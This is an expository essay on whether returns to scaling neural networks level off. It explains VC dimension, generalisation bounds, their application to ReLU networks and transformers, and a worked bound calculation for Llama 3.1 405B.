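# Do returns to scaling neural networks level off? VC dimension, scaling laws and the location of a plateau

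## The question and the concepts it needs

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It is made of many simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed non-linear function. The parameters are the weights and constants of all the units. Training is a search for parameter values that make the network's outputs match a collection of examples, the training data. It proceeds in many small steps, each adjusting the parameters in a direction that reduces the mismatch. Compute is the amount of arithmetic training takes, and it grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the amount of data. Much of the progress since 2020 in language models, the networks that predict text, has come from increases in parameters, data and compute.

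Researchers disagree about whether that can go on. One side argues from statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what one can infer from a finite sample. A large network can fit almost any pattern, including accidents of the sample, so on this view added size must eventually stop helping with new data. The other side points to measurements showing that language models' error on unseen text has kept falling as models and data grew together. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, call the conflict a mystery. The standard theoretical breakdown of error includes a term that grows with model size and eventually raises the total, but the formulas researchers fit to real networks have no such term, so the error they predict only falls.

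A blog post, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, presents a stronger version of the capacity argument. If the classical results are tight up to constants, no network with even 100,000 parameters should do anything useful on data outside its training set. Yet the post also notes that by the mid-2010s, networks with tens of millions of parameters were solving image-recognition problems on which other methods had made little headway. The phrase "diminishing returns" doesn't distinguish between networks that are useless on new data, networks that get worse as they grow, and networks that merely stop improving.

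### What "diminishing returns" can mean

In the ordinary economic sense, diminishing returns means that each further unit of input improves the result by less than the unit before. The economist Scott Sumner gives an example in *The Importance of Diminishing Returns* (Econlib, November 2024). Someone who has absorbed ten well-chosen economics textbooks and then reads a hundred more will not know ten times as much economics, and Sumner doubts they would know even twice as much. The example does not imply that the reader ever stops learning.

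Stone (2025) argues formally in *Why bigger training sets must yield diminishing returns* that adding one item to a training set of n items can add at most ½ log₂((n + 1)/n) bits of information. This bound falls from half a bit when n is 1 to about 0.007 bits when n is 100. But the bounds for n items add up to ½ log₂(n + 1), which grows without limit, so returns can diminish without having a ceiling.

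A plateau is a ceiling that performance approaches but does not pass, however much the input increases. In a reversal, performance gets worse as the model grows.

Some simple curves show the difference. A quantity y follows a power law in x when y is proportional to x raised to a fixed exponent. Suppose y is an error, x is the amount of some input, and y = x^-0.1. Each doubling of x then multiplies the error by about 0.93, however large x already is, but takes twice as much additional input as the last doubling. Halving the error takes ten doublings, which increase x by a factor of 1,024. The table compares this curve with one that has a constant added and one that has a small rising term added.

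| Input x | x^-0.1 | 0.2 + 0.8x^-0.1 | x^-0.1 + 0.0005x^0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The pure power law and the curve with the constant both show diminishing returns. On the pure power law, the first thousandfold increase in x lowers the error by 0.50 and the next lowers it by only 0.25. Only the curve with the constant has a floor, at 0.2. At x = 10^12 its error is 0.25, while the error on the pure power law is 0.06 and still falling toward zero. On the curve with the rising term, the error falls and then rises, and by x = 10^6 half of the earlier reduction is gone.

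Telling whether a curve has a floor is harder than the table suggests. A pure power law with a smaller exponent, x^-0.066, gives 1, 0.63 and 0.40 at the same three points, very close to the curve with the floor. With a little noise in the measurements, nobody could tell which curve had produced them. The two differ clearly only at much larger x. When x is 10^12, the pure power law gives 0.16 and the curve with the floor gives 0.25.

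Researchers usually plot scaling curves with both axes logarithmic, which turns a pure power law into a straight line. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) warns that this line looks like steady progress with no diminishing returns, although each equal step along the horizontal axis multiplies the input by a fixed factor. A floor appears as a gradual bend in the line.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on machine learning, gives "diminishing returns" a fourth meaning. Returns under a power law diminish from the first example onwards, and the people who design large models plan on it, so *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* reserves the phrase for results that are worse than the known power law predicts. In a comment under Sumner's post at Econlib, Gwern wrote that "the returns have always diminished, right from the start", and that the real news in the rumours then circulating about new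 models would be a shortfall beyond the predicted decline. An earlier essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, says that the increase in size of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, "did not run into diminishing or negative returns". This contradicts the comment if the phrase has the economist's sense, but the two are consistent if it means that GPT-3 did no worse than the trend.

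Arguments about AI often shift between different meanings of "diminishing returns". In *Breaking news*, Gary Marcus claims in the headline that scaling will never lead to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities), and he sums up a new preprint on data and scaling with the words "diminishing returns are what we can expect". The headline is true only if performance plateaus below human level, which doesn't follow from smaller gains per unit of scale. Marcus argues separately that such systems generalise badly beyond the neighbourhood of their training examples, and that argument has to be judged on its own merits.

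Returns to scaling also depend on whether parameters and training data grow together. OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling, as quoted in 12 Grams of Carbon's *The Final "Ilya's Papers to Carmack" Paper*, describes "a regime of diminishing returns" when one increases and the other does not. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) describes how, with a fixed dataset, test error first falls as the model grows, then saturates at a level that depends on the amount of data, and at some point starts to rise. All three of the basic claims therefore hold at different points on the same curve. The fixed-dataset case leaves open what happens under joint scaling, the practice in dispute, where parameters and training data increase together.

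### Test error and its three parts

Training error is a network's average error on the examples used to fit it. Test error is its average error on new examples from the same source, which is what matters to anyone who wants to use the network. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. A network that has memorised its examples and learned nothing else has a training error near zero and a large gap.

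For a classifier that answers yes or no, error is the share of wrong answers. Language models need a finer measure because they assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Their test loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over unseen text and measured in nats. The loss on a single token is 0.69 nats if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 2.30 nats if it gave it a probability of one tenth.

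A network's architecture is the number of units and the wiring between them. Its hypothesis class is the set of all functions that this architecture can compute across every possible setting of the parameters. Training picks one function from this class. A larger network generally has a larger class, with more functions that suit the task and many more that fit the training data by luck.

This makes it possible to split the test error of a trained network into three parts:

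test error = irreducible error + approximation error + estimation error

The irreducible error is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because the data are partly random. For example, no reader, however well informed, can be sure of the name that follows "and the winner of the raffle is". Approximation error is any further error made by the best function in the class. Estimation error is any error the trained network makes beyond that, because a finite sample is not enough to identify the best function in the class.

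Suppose that a tenth of the labels in some data source are wrong at random, that the best available classifier of a given type errs on 15% of new cases, and that the classifier found by training errs on 22%. The irreducible error is then 10 points, the approximation error 5 and the estimation error 7. Estimation error is the difference between two functions' performance on the same source, and is easy to confuse with the generalisation gap, which is the difference in one function's performance between two sets of data.

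Authors differ on whether approximation error includes the irreducible error. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, include it, and note in a footnote that others do not. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) treats the two separately, as do Lin and colleagues, who call the remaining part "excess risk" and let it include any shortcoming of the training procedure. The choice matters when discussing floors, because an approximation error that includes the irreducible part cannot vanish for noisy data, however large the network.

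More data reduces the estimation error but not the approximation error. A larger hypothesis class can reduce the approximation error, but it may also raise the estimation error, because the learner has more candidates to choose from with the same sample. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, call this the approximation-complexity trade-off, and they caution that the analysis behind it gives only upper bounds on the error. Neither more data nor more parameters changes the irreducible error.

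So the constant 0.2 in the table could stand for two things. If the data grows but the network's size is fixed, the error can level off at the irreducible error plus the approximation error, and a larger network might then reach a lower error. If parameters and data both grow, and training makes good use of them, the irreducible error may be all that is left. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) describes scaling laws as power-law decreases of error with more data, larger networks or more compute. Such laws often include a constant like this one, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) writes it explicitly as an irreducible term.

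### Shattering and the VC dimension

The capacity argument concerns the estimation error and requires a measure of how rich a hypothesis class is. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Counting the functions in the class would not work, since even the class of all straight lines is infinite.

A straight line can classify points on a plane by labelling those on one side "yes" and those on the other "no", with either side allowed to be "yes". Three points that do not lie in a row can be labelled in eight ways. In two of these labellings, all the points have the same label, and a line with all three points on one side produces either. In the other six, one point differs from the remaining two, and a line can separate it because a line can cut off any single corner of a triangle. The class of straight-line classifiers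 therefore shatters the three points, meaning that it can produce all eight labellings.

With four points this always fails. Suppose first that the points form a four-sided figure with no corner pointing inwards. Label two opposite corners yes and the other two no. The diagonals of the figure cross, and a line that separated the two pairs would have to put the crossing point on both of its sides. The alternative is that one point lies inside the triangle of the other three, or on its edge. Label that point no and the others yes: any half of the plane that contains the three outer points contains the whole triangle, and the inner point with it. (Four points in a row fail as well, because one cut cannot produce alternating labels.)

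The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of points that it shatters. The class needs to shatter only one set of that size. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3, even though no line can separate the middle of three points in a row from the other two. If a class shatters sets of every size, its VC dimension is infinite.

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced the idea of VC dimension in the Soviet Union in the late 1960s, while studying the conditions under which the observed frequencies of many events converge together to their true probabilities. Learning theorists later used it to measure the capacity of a class of classifiers.

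This matters for learning because known examples carry information about unknown ones only if the class of functions rules out some labelings. As Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David write, "If someone can explain every phenomenon, his explanations are worthless." If we know that some straight line separates the points labeled yes from those labeled no, what we can infer depends on the points. For the corners of a triangle, two labels give no information about the third, because some line fits either answer. For the corners of a square, three labels can determine the fourth. If two opposite corners are yes and a third is no, the last must be yes, because no line can separate one opposite pair from the other.

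In simple cases the VC dimension equals the number of parameters. A straight-line classifier in the plane has two weights and a constant, and its dimension is 3. A rectangle with upright sides has four edges to set, and the class of such rectangles has dimension 4. But the two numbers can differ. Petersen and Zech give the example of a classifier on the number line that outputs yes wherever sin(wx) is zero or more. It has one parameter, w, but its VC dimension is infinite, because w can be made so large that the wave oscillates fast enough to fit any pattern of labels on suitably placed points.

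The definition of VC dimension doesn't refer to the data a classifier will be used on or the method that selects the classifier from its class. Two networks with the same architecture belong to the same class, which has a single VC dimension, even if one was trained on correctly labelled photographs and the other on randomly labelled ones. This is why generalisation bounds based on the VC dimension, which are theorems that cap the gap between training and test error, are so general.

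## What the VC theorems prove about neural networks

The VC theorems bound a classifier's generalisation gap in terms of the VC dimension d of its hypothesis class and the number n of training examples. Their only assumption about the data is that the training examples and the new cases are drawn independently from the same distribution.

### From one classifier to a whole class

If a yes/no classifier is fixed before looking at any data, its training error is an average over n independent trials, like the share of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, the probability that the training error differs from the test error by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). With 100,000 examples, the probability of a gap of more than one percentage point is at most about 4 in a billion.

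Training breaks the condition because it uses the data to pick the classifier. If 1,024 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, on average one of them gets all ten right, but that person's record doesn't help predict the next ten tosses. Searching a large class for the function with the lowest training error is like picking that person out of the crowd.

The remedy is to show that no function in the class has a large gap. In a class of M functions, the probability that at least one of them has a large gap is at most M times the probability for a single function. This is the union bound. For a million functions and 100,000 examples, the probability of any gap above one percentage point is still only about 0.4%. Solving for the gap gives a limit that holds for all M functions at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

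gap ≤ √( ln(2M/δ) / 2n )

The bound depends on the number of functions only through its logarithm, so it can be small even for an enormous class. But a network whose parameters can take any real value can represent infinitely many functions, so the formula gives no finite bound.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis got around this by counting labellings instead of functions. The growth function Π(m) is the largest number of different labellings the class can produce on any m points. Two functions that agree on all m points count once, so Π(m) is at most 2^m, even for an infinite class. It equals 2^m only when m is at most d.

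The test error depends on every possible input, so counting labellings of the training points is not quite enough. The proof therefore uses a second sample of n fresh examples. A function's error on this sample will probably be close to its test error, so if its training error is far from its test error, its errors on the two samples will probably differ too. It is then enough to bound the probability that some function does much better on one half of the 2n examples than on the other. The functions in the class can label those examples in at most Π(2n) ways. For any one labelling, the probability that a random split produces a large difference between the halves falls exponentially with n. The union bound then works as before, with Π(2n) in place of M.

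What remains is how fast Π grows. If it kept doubling with every added point, its logarithm would grow in proportion to n and the bound would never shrink. The Sauer–Shelah lemma rules this out for any class with a finite VC dimension. Once m passes d, the growth function is at most the number of ways to choose d or fewer points out of m, which is at most (em/d)^d, where e is 2.718. This is a polynomial in m. For straight lines in the plane, where d is 3, the numbers separate quickly:

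| Points | All labellings | Most that straight lines can produce | Sauer–Shelah limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 15 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 92 | 176 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 9,902 | 166,751 |

The lemma follows from the fact that any collection of labellings shatters at least as many subsets of the points as it has members, counting the empty set as shattered. The proof is by induction. A single labelling shatters the empty set, so the claim holds for a collection of one. A larger collection has some point on which its members disagree, and we can split it into those that label the point yes and those that label it no. By induction, each part shatters at least as many subsets as it has members. None of these subsets contains the chosen point, because its label doesn't vary within a part. If both parts shatter the same subset, adding their totals counts it twice, but the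 whole collection also shatters that subset with the chosen point added. The whole collection therefore shatters at least as many subsets as it has members. Since a class of VC dimension d shatters no set of more than d points, it cannot produce more labellings than there are subsets with at most d points.

Replacing M with (2en/d)^d gives a gap of order √(d ln(n/d)/n). Chaining, a more delicate version of the argument, removes the logarithm and leaves √(d/n). In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) credit this step to Michel Talagrand's 1994 work. The bound on the gap also limits the estimation error. If every function's gap is at most g, the function with the lowest training error has a test error at most 2g above that of the best function in the class.

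### The size of the bound

For actual numbers one needs a version with its constants. He and Tao (2020), in *Recent advances in deep learning theory*, give one that holds for every function in the class with probability at least 1 − δ:

test error ≤ training error + √( 2d ln(en/d) / n ) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

For a class of VC dimension 1,000 and a δ of 5%, the last term is below half a percentage point even with 100,000 examples. The table compares the full bound with the two simple rates, in percentage points.

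| | n = 100,000 | n = 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| √(d/n) | 10 | 1 |
| He and Tao's bound on the gap | 34 | 4.6 |
| d/n | 1 | 0.01 |

A hundred times more data divides √(d/n) by ten. The explicit bound falls a little more slowly because it contains a logarithm, and with 100,000 examples it is more than three times √(d/n).

The d/n row applies when some function in the class makes no errors, which is called the realisable case. Bad functions are easier to rule out here. A classifier that errs on 1% of examples has about a 4 in 100,000 chance of classifying 1,000 of them without a mistake, so a perfect record is strong evidence that a classifier's error rate is below 1%. If the best function errs on 20% of examples, a rival that errs on 21% is much harder to tell apart from it, because chance alone moves both scores by more than a percentage point on a sample of that size. The relevant rate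 for language models is √(d/n), because text has irreducible error above zero and so no function can predict it without errors.

In the realisable case, picking any function with zero training error can increase the error by a logarithmic factor, and for decades nobody knew whether another method could avoid this. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, eliminated the factor with an algorithm that may output a classifier from outside the class. Its error is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/n, which matches the earlier lower bounds, as *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) notes. Ben-David and colleagues cite a 2024 result that achieves optimal guarantees with a much simpler method, a majority vote among three classifiers that each minimise training error.

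### Lower bounds and the worst distribution

Lower bounds show that the rates d/n and √(d/n) are the best possible for a guarantee that covers every distribution of the data. For any learning algorithm, there is a distribution in the realisable case on which it needs on the order of d/ε examples to reach an error of ε. In the general case, there is a distribution on which it needs on the order of d/ε² examples to come within ε of the best function in the class. Setting each rate equal to ε and solving for n gives the same numbers of examples, up to constants.

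The proofs construct a distribution that makes learning hard. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) gives one for the realisable case. The distribution assigns probability 1 − 4ε to one of d + 1 points that the class shatters and divides the remaining 4ε equally among the other d. Nearly every example is then a copy of the common point, so the learner is slow to see the rare points, which account for all the difficulty.

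With d = 1,000 and ε = 1%, each rare point has a probability of 0.004%. A sample of 12,500 examples contains about 500 draws from the rare points, some of them repeats, so about 600 of the 1,000 never appear. Because the class shatters the set, the sampled points' labels give no information about the rest. If the true labels are random, any algorithm gets half of the missing 600 wrong on average, which gives a test error of about 1.2%.

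In the general case, the usual construction gives each of d points a label that is "yes" slightly more or slightly less than half the time. Telling a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from one that lands heads 49% takes thousands of tosses, and the learner must do this separately for each point. Ben-David and colleagues describe a 2014 result by Shai Ben-David and Ruth Urner showing that, for every d, there is a class of VC dimension d for which learning can still take on the order of d/ε² examples even when a fixed rule outside the class sets every label without noise.

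The upper bounds therefore hold for every distribution, while the lower bounds hold for the worst one. In the constructions above, the label of one point is unrelated to the labels of the rest. Photographs and sentences have more structure; for example, similar images usually show similar things. The lower bounds do not determine how many examples a given network needs on such data.

### The VC dimension of threshold and ReLU networks

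To apply these theorems to a network, we need its VC dimension, which depends on the number of parameters W, usually on the number of layers L, and on the non-linear function inside each unit. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) collects the known results and proves those for the most common type of unit.

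A threshold unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum exceeds a cut-off and 0 otherwise. Networks of threshold units with W parameters have a VC dimension of order W log W, whatever their depth. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. For ReLU networks, the VC dimension also depends on depth. Bartlett and colleagues prove that the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with W parameters and L layers lies between c·WL log(W/L) and C·WL log W, where c and C are constants. In practical networks L is much smaller than W, so the two bounds differ only by a constant factor.

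The upper limit comes from counting labellings. On a given input, each ReLU is either on or off, depending on the parameters. For m inputs, the boundaries between on and off divide the parameter space into regions. Within each region, the network's output is a polynomial in the parameters, with a degree no higher than the number of layers. A theorem by Hugh Warren limits how many combinations of signs a set of polynomials can take. Applied layer by layer, it limits the number of labellings to roughly m to the power WL. Shattering m points requires 2^m labellings, which exceeds this limit once m is larger than order WL log W.

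The lower limit comes from a network that stores labels in the digits of its weights. Suppose that it has 10,000 weights with 100 binary digits each, and that every input is a pair of indices, one for a weight and one for a digit. The first layer picks out the weight. The later layers strip off its digits one at a time, and the network outputs the digit at the right position. Choosing the digits freely produces every possible labelling of the million inputs. By the formula that Bartlett and colleagues give for the construction, the network needs only 13,202 parameters, in 503 layers. (Stripping off several digits at a time yields the logarithm in the lower limit.)

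Their upper bound also shows that parameters near the input can add more to the VC dimension than parameters near the output. It replaces L with an effective depth, the average number of layers from a parameter to the output. If the parameters are spread evenly over the layers, the effective depth is about half of L.

No formula in W and L can bound the VC dimension for every kind of unit, because the sine classifier that Petersen and Zech describe has a single parameter and an infinite VC dimension. Networks built with the exponential function, which is smooth like the sine but does not oscillate, have a finite VC dimension. The known upper bounds for these networks are much larger than those for ReLU networks, which matters for language models because the standard transformer uses the exponential.

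### Transformers

A transformer, the architecture of most current language models, processes a sequence of up to T tokens, called its context. Each layer has two stages. The first stage is attention. For each position, the network scores that position and all earlier ones, then averages the information at those positions using weights that depend on the scores. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Standard transformers use softmax attention, where the weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Theorists often study hard attention instead, where the position with the highest score gets all the weight, and positions that tie for the highest score share it.

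Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, prove that a hard-attention transformer with W parameters, L layers and a context of T tokens has a VC dimension of at most order LW log(TW). They also construct one that comes close to this limit, with a VC dimension of order LW log(TW/L). Both results are for transformers with ReLU feed-forward networks, exact real arithmetic, position encodings fixed in advance and no normalisation, a rescaling step that most real transformers include. The classifier gives a yes/no answer, though the paper describes the extension to more classes as standard.

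The bounds depend on the context length T only through its logarithm, so doubling T adds very little. With hard attention, only the ranking of the scores matters, and each comparison of two scores again depends on the sign of a polynomial in the parameters. A longer context adds many such polynomials, of order T³ per attention head, but the upper bound depends on the logarithm of their number. In the construction for the lower bound, the context lists every possible labelling of a small group of inputs, and the parameters determine which entry attention looks up. A context of 8,192 tokens has room for every labelling of 12 inputs, so one look-up supplies 12 labels.

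Yang and colleagues extend the analysis to models that write out T′ intermediate tokens before an answer and are trained on all of them. The number of examples needed for a given error is then proportional to LW log((T + T′)W), up to logarithmic terms in the error and the confidence level. Because T′, like the context length T, appears only inside the logarithm, a longer chain of reasoning raises the number of examples needed only slightly.

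Their theorem doesn't cover softmax attention, because softmax uses exponentials. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound of order T⁴ on the VC dimension with softmax attention. Attention computes one exponential for each pair of positions, so the number of exponentials is of order T², and the proof uses a theorem from real geometry whose bound grows with the square of that number. The paper's best lower bound is only of order T, so the true VC dimension could be far below T⁴.

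Dooley and colleagues make fewer assumptions about the architecture than Yang and colleagues do. Their result covers normalisation and learned position encodings, and assumes only exact real arithmetic and ReLU feed-forward networks. But the depth, width and number of parameters are fixed, and the theorem does not specify how the constant in front of T⁴ depends on them. The result therefore describes how the capacity of one transformer changes as its inputs get longer. It cannot be used to compare a small transformer with a large one, which is the comparison required to answer a question about scaling.

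### A worked example: Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B is a language model that Meta released in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, reports that the model has 405 billion parameters in 126 layers and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, at first in sequences of 8,192 tokens. A language model's yes/no error can be measured by counting a prediction as wrong when the token with the highest probability is not the one that comes next.

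The hard-attention formula gives a rough VC dimension in three steps:

- L × W is 126 × 405 billion, or about 5.1 × 10^13.
- T × W is 8,192 × 405 billion, or about 3.3 × 10^15, and its logarithm to base 2 is 51.6.
- The product of 5.1 × 10^13 and 51.6 is about 2.6 × 10^15.

This is about 170 times the number of training tokens. The square root of 170 is about 13, so the bound limits the gap between test error and training error to 1,300 percentage points. No error rate can exceed 100%, so the bound is vacuous. He and Tao describe the same problem for deep networks in general, where the bound can exceed the greatest possible loss.

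The figure of 170 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the theorem omits its constant factor and the base of the logarithm is arbitrary. Natural logarithms would give about 120, and using the effective depth would halve either figure. Neither change brings the ratio close to 1. The model also falls outside the theorem's assumptions, because it uses softmax attention and its feed-forward networks use SwiGLU, a smooth unit that multiplies two signals. For a simpler unit of the same kind, the gated ReLU, Yang and colleagues' method gives a bound with an additional factor of L, which would make the ratio over a hundred times larger. The T⁴ bound for softmax is also too large to be useful, since 8,192 to the fourth power is 4.5 × 10^15 before multiplying by the unknown constant.

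Much of this capacity is unavailable in practice. Spread over 405 billion parameters, 2.6 × 10^15 labels is about 6,500 per parameter, and the constructions that reach such numbers store the labels in distant digits of the weights. Computers store each parameter in a limited number of bits, commonly 16. Dooley and colleagues point out that engineers routinely round the weights of trained models to even lower precision without a catastrophic loss of accuracy, so the models cannot be relying on distant digits.

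With 16 bits per parameter the hypothesis class is finite, and the formula for M functions applies after all. The parameters of the model take up 16W bits, so there are at most 2^(16W) different functions. The logarithm of this number is 16W ln 2, or about 4.5 trillion, and the term for δ is negligible beside it. The bound is then

gap ≤ √( 16W ln 2 / 2n ) = √( 4.5 trillion / 31.2 trillion ) ≈ 0.38

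This is below 1, so the bound is no longer vacuous, but it is weak. If the model's top choice were wrong for half of the training tokens, the bound would allow it to be wrong for up to 88% of new ones. But the derivation works for any architecture, including those that use softmax or SwiGLU, because it counts only the possible contents of the parameter file. A shorter description of the trained model would give a smaller bound, and the stronger results for language models start from this idea.

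The figure of 0.38 depends on treating the 15.6 trillion tokens as independent examples, which they are not. Words in the same article share a topic and an author, and often repeat. It is safer to treat each sequence of 8,192 tokens as one example and use its average error, which also lies between 0 and 1. That leaves about 1.9 billion examples, and the bound rises to 34, or 3,400 percentage points. If it takes more than about seven tokens to provide as much information as one independent example, the bound exceeds 1 and is vacuous. Even whole sequences may not be independent, since a long document can fill several of them.

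If we treat each token as an example, the counting bound depends only on r, the number of tokens per parameter, and simplifies to √(5.5/r).

| Tokens per parameter | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| 5.5 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.53 |
| 38.5 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 |

A model with a smaller bound on the gap can still perform worse. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. That is nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, which gives a bound of about 0.05. Yet on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the finished 8-billion-parameter model scores 69.4%, while the 405-billion-parameter model scores 87.3%. A larger network can reach a lower error on both training data and new data.

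If parameters and training tokens grow in proportion, the counting bound stays at 0.38. The VC bound gets worse, because it contains the factor L log(TW), which increases as networks become deeper and larger. Meta's scaling experiments suggest that the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises slightly with compute. In their fit, the best number of training tokens grows as compute to the power 0.53, so a thousandfold increase in compute would raise the tokens per parameter by about half and lower the counting bound from 0.38 to 0.31. These figures are upper limits, and the actual gap can shrink even if its limit doesn't, so a constant bound does not by itself imply a plateau.

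## The argument from VC dimension to a plateau

Nobody seems to have published an argument that runs from VC dimension, by name, to a ceiling on what larger networks can do. The closest is a historical claim in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, where Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026) ask why AI research lost funding and confidence in the mid-1970s and again around 1990. They describe three kinds of formal barrier: functions that the models of the day could not represent, training problems too hard to solve, and statistical guarantees that were vacuous for the amount of data available. They claim only that these barriers fit the disappointments of the time, and explicitly deny that the theorems alone caused the winters.

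Vladimir Vapnik has himself criticised deep learning, but on other grounds. According to KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015), a report from a conference where he spoke, his central objection was that deep learning with big data is brute force. In a lecture covered in NYU's *Prestigious AI Series Wraps up with Lecture by the Father of Machine Learning*, he said that learning machines need smart ways of analysing data more than they need big data. Both complaints are about efficiency, and a method that uses examples inefficiently can still improve with every further one.

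Recent claims of a ceiling don't depend on VC dimension either. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, holds that general intelligence cannot emerge from current neural networks "regardless of scale", mainly because they lack the structure that genuine understanding would require. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) relies on a curve fitted to test scores. Any precise version of the VC argument is therefore a reconstruction. A fair one has four steps:

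1. The VC dimension d of a network grows at least roughly in proportion to its number of parameters W.
2. With n training examples, the estimation error can be of order √(d/n).
3. Beyond some size, a larger network therefore loses more through estimation error than it gains through lower approximation error.
4. So test error stops falling as networks grow.

The VC theorems support steps 1 and 2, where "can be" in step 2 refers to the worst distribution of the data. The theorems alone don't establish step 3, which also depends on whether the amount of data grows with the network and whether the error in practice is as large as the worst-case error.

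### More data for a fixed network

If the network's size stays fixed while the data grows, a plateau is certain unless the network can already represent the best possible predictor. The estimation error shrinks towards zero, but the irreducible error and the approximation error remain.

Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar give the example of XOR, in which two opposite corners of a square are labeled yes and the other two no. If the corners come up equally often, the best straight line misclassifies one of the four, so its error is 25% however many training examples there are. A network with two hidden units can classify all four correctly. The labels contain no noise, so the 25% floor comes from the restriction to straight lines.

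*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) reports a simulation with the same outcome. The quantity to predict depended on 10 out of 1,000 possible variables. An "expert" model used nine of the right variables and one wrong one. It learned quickly from little data, then levelled off because more examples could not make up for the missing variable. A model with all 1,000 variables, trained with a penalty that favours using few of them, did worse than the expert model at first but later overtook it.

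This version of the argument is valid, but it applies only to a model of fixed size. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) distinguishes a plateau caused by too few parameters, where the network cannot represent a good solution, from one caused by too little data, where the network could represent the solution but training cannot find it. The remedy for the first kind is a larger network, and developers already build larger networks.

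### A larger network on fixed data

If the network grows while the data stays the same, √(d/n) rises. With 10 million examples, it is 1% for a class of VC dimension 1,000, 10% for one of 100,000, and 100% for one of 10 million. According to the VC argument, error should therefore rise too.

But an upper bound can rise while the error stays the same. If we add functions to a class that the training procedure never selects, the VC dimension may rise greatly, and the bound with it, but the procedure still returns the same function, with the same test error. This is because the bound has to hold for every function in the class, including those that training would never reach.

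The lower bounds apply to every learning algorithm, but they don't show that a larger network does worse on the same task. For any algorithm and any class of VC dimension d, there is a distribution on which the algorithm's expected error exceeds that of the best function in the class by at least order √(d/n), or d/n in the realisable case. This distribution depends on both the algorithm and the class. The standard construction uses 1,000 unrelated points for a class of dimension 1,000, and a million for a class of dimension one million. When a developer replaces a small network with a large one, the task doesn't become harder to match. On the task with 1,000 unrelated points, a learner using the larger class does no worse than one using the smaller class if both remember the labels they have seen, since neither can infer the other labels from those.

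The worst distribution also changes with the number of examples. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) make this their main criticism of the VC framework in *A Theory of Universal Learning*. A learning curve shows how a learner's error on one distribution falls as the number of examples grows. The VC bound takes the highest error over all distributions separately for each number of examples, so it traces the upper envelope of many learning curves and need not follow any of them.

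The construction from the lower bounds shows how large the difference can be. Suppose 1,000 rare points share a total probability q, their labels are random, and all other inputs are easy. A learner guesses on each rare point it hasn't seen and is wrong half the time. After n examples its expected error is about (q/2)e^(−qn/1000), which falls exponentially in n. The table gives this error for three values of q, and the highest error possible for any q.

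| Total probability of the rare points | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.84% | 0.0002% | practically 0 |
| 1% | 0.45% | 0.18% | 0.00002% |
| 0.1% | 0.050% | 0.045% | 0.018% |
| Worst value of q | 1.84% | 0.18% | 0.018% |

The bottom row falls only in proportion to 1/n, as VC theory predicts for the realisable case, because it uses a different distribution in each column. Training on one source of data corresponds to one of the rows above it.

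Bousquet and colleagues then ask how fast error must fall if the guarantee has to hold for every distribution but its constants may depend on the distribution. They call this universal learning, and they prove that any class of at least three functions falls into one of three cases. Either the error can fall exponentially on every distribution, or the best possible guarantee is 1/n, or no rate, however slow, can be guaranteed.

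The VC dimension does not determine which answer applies. For example, classifiers that output yes for every number at or above some cut-off have VC dimension 1 whether the inputs are whole numbers or all real numbers. With whole numbers, the error falls exponentially, because the learner makes no more mistakes once it has seen the nearest possible inputs on either side of the cut-off. With real numbers, a gap always remains between the largest "no" and the smallest "yes" the learner has seen, and for evenly spread inputs it shrinks only as 1/n.

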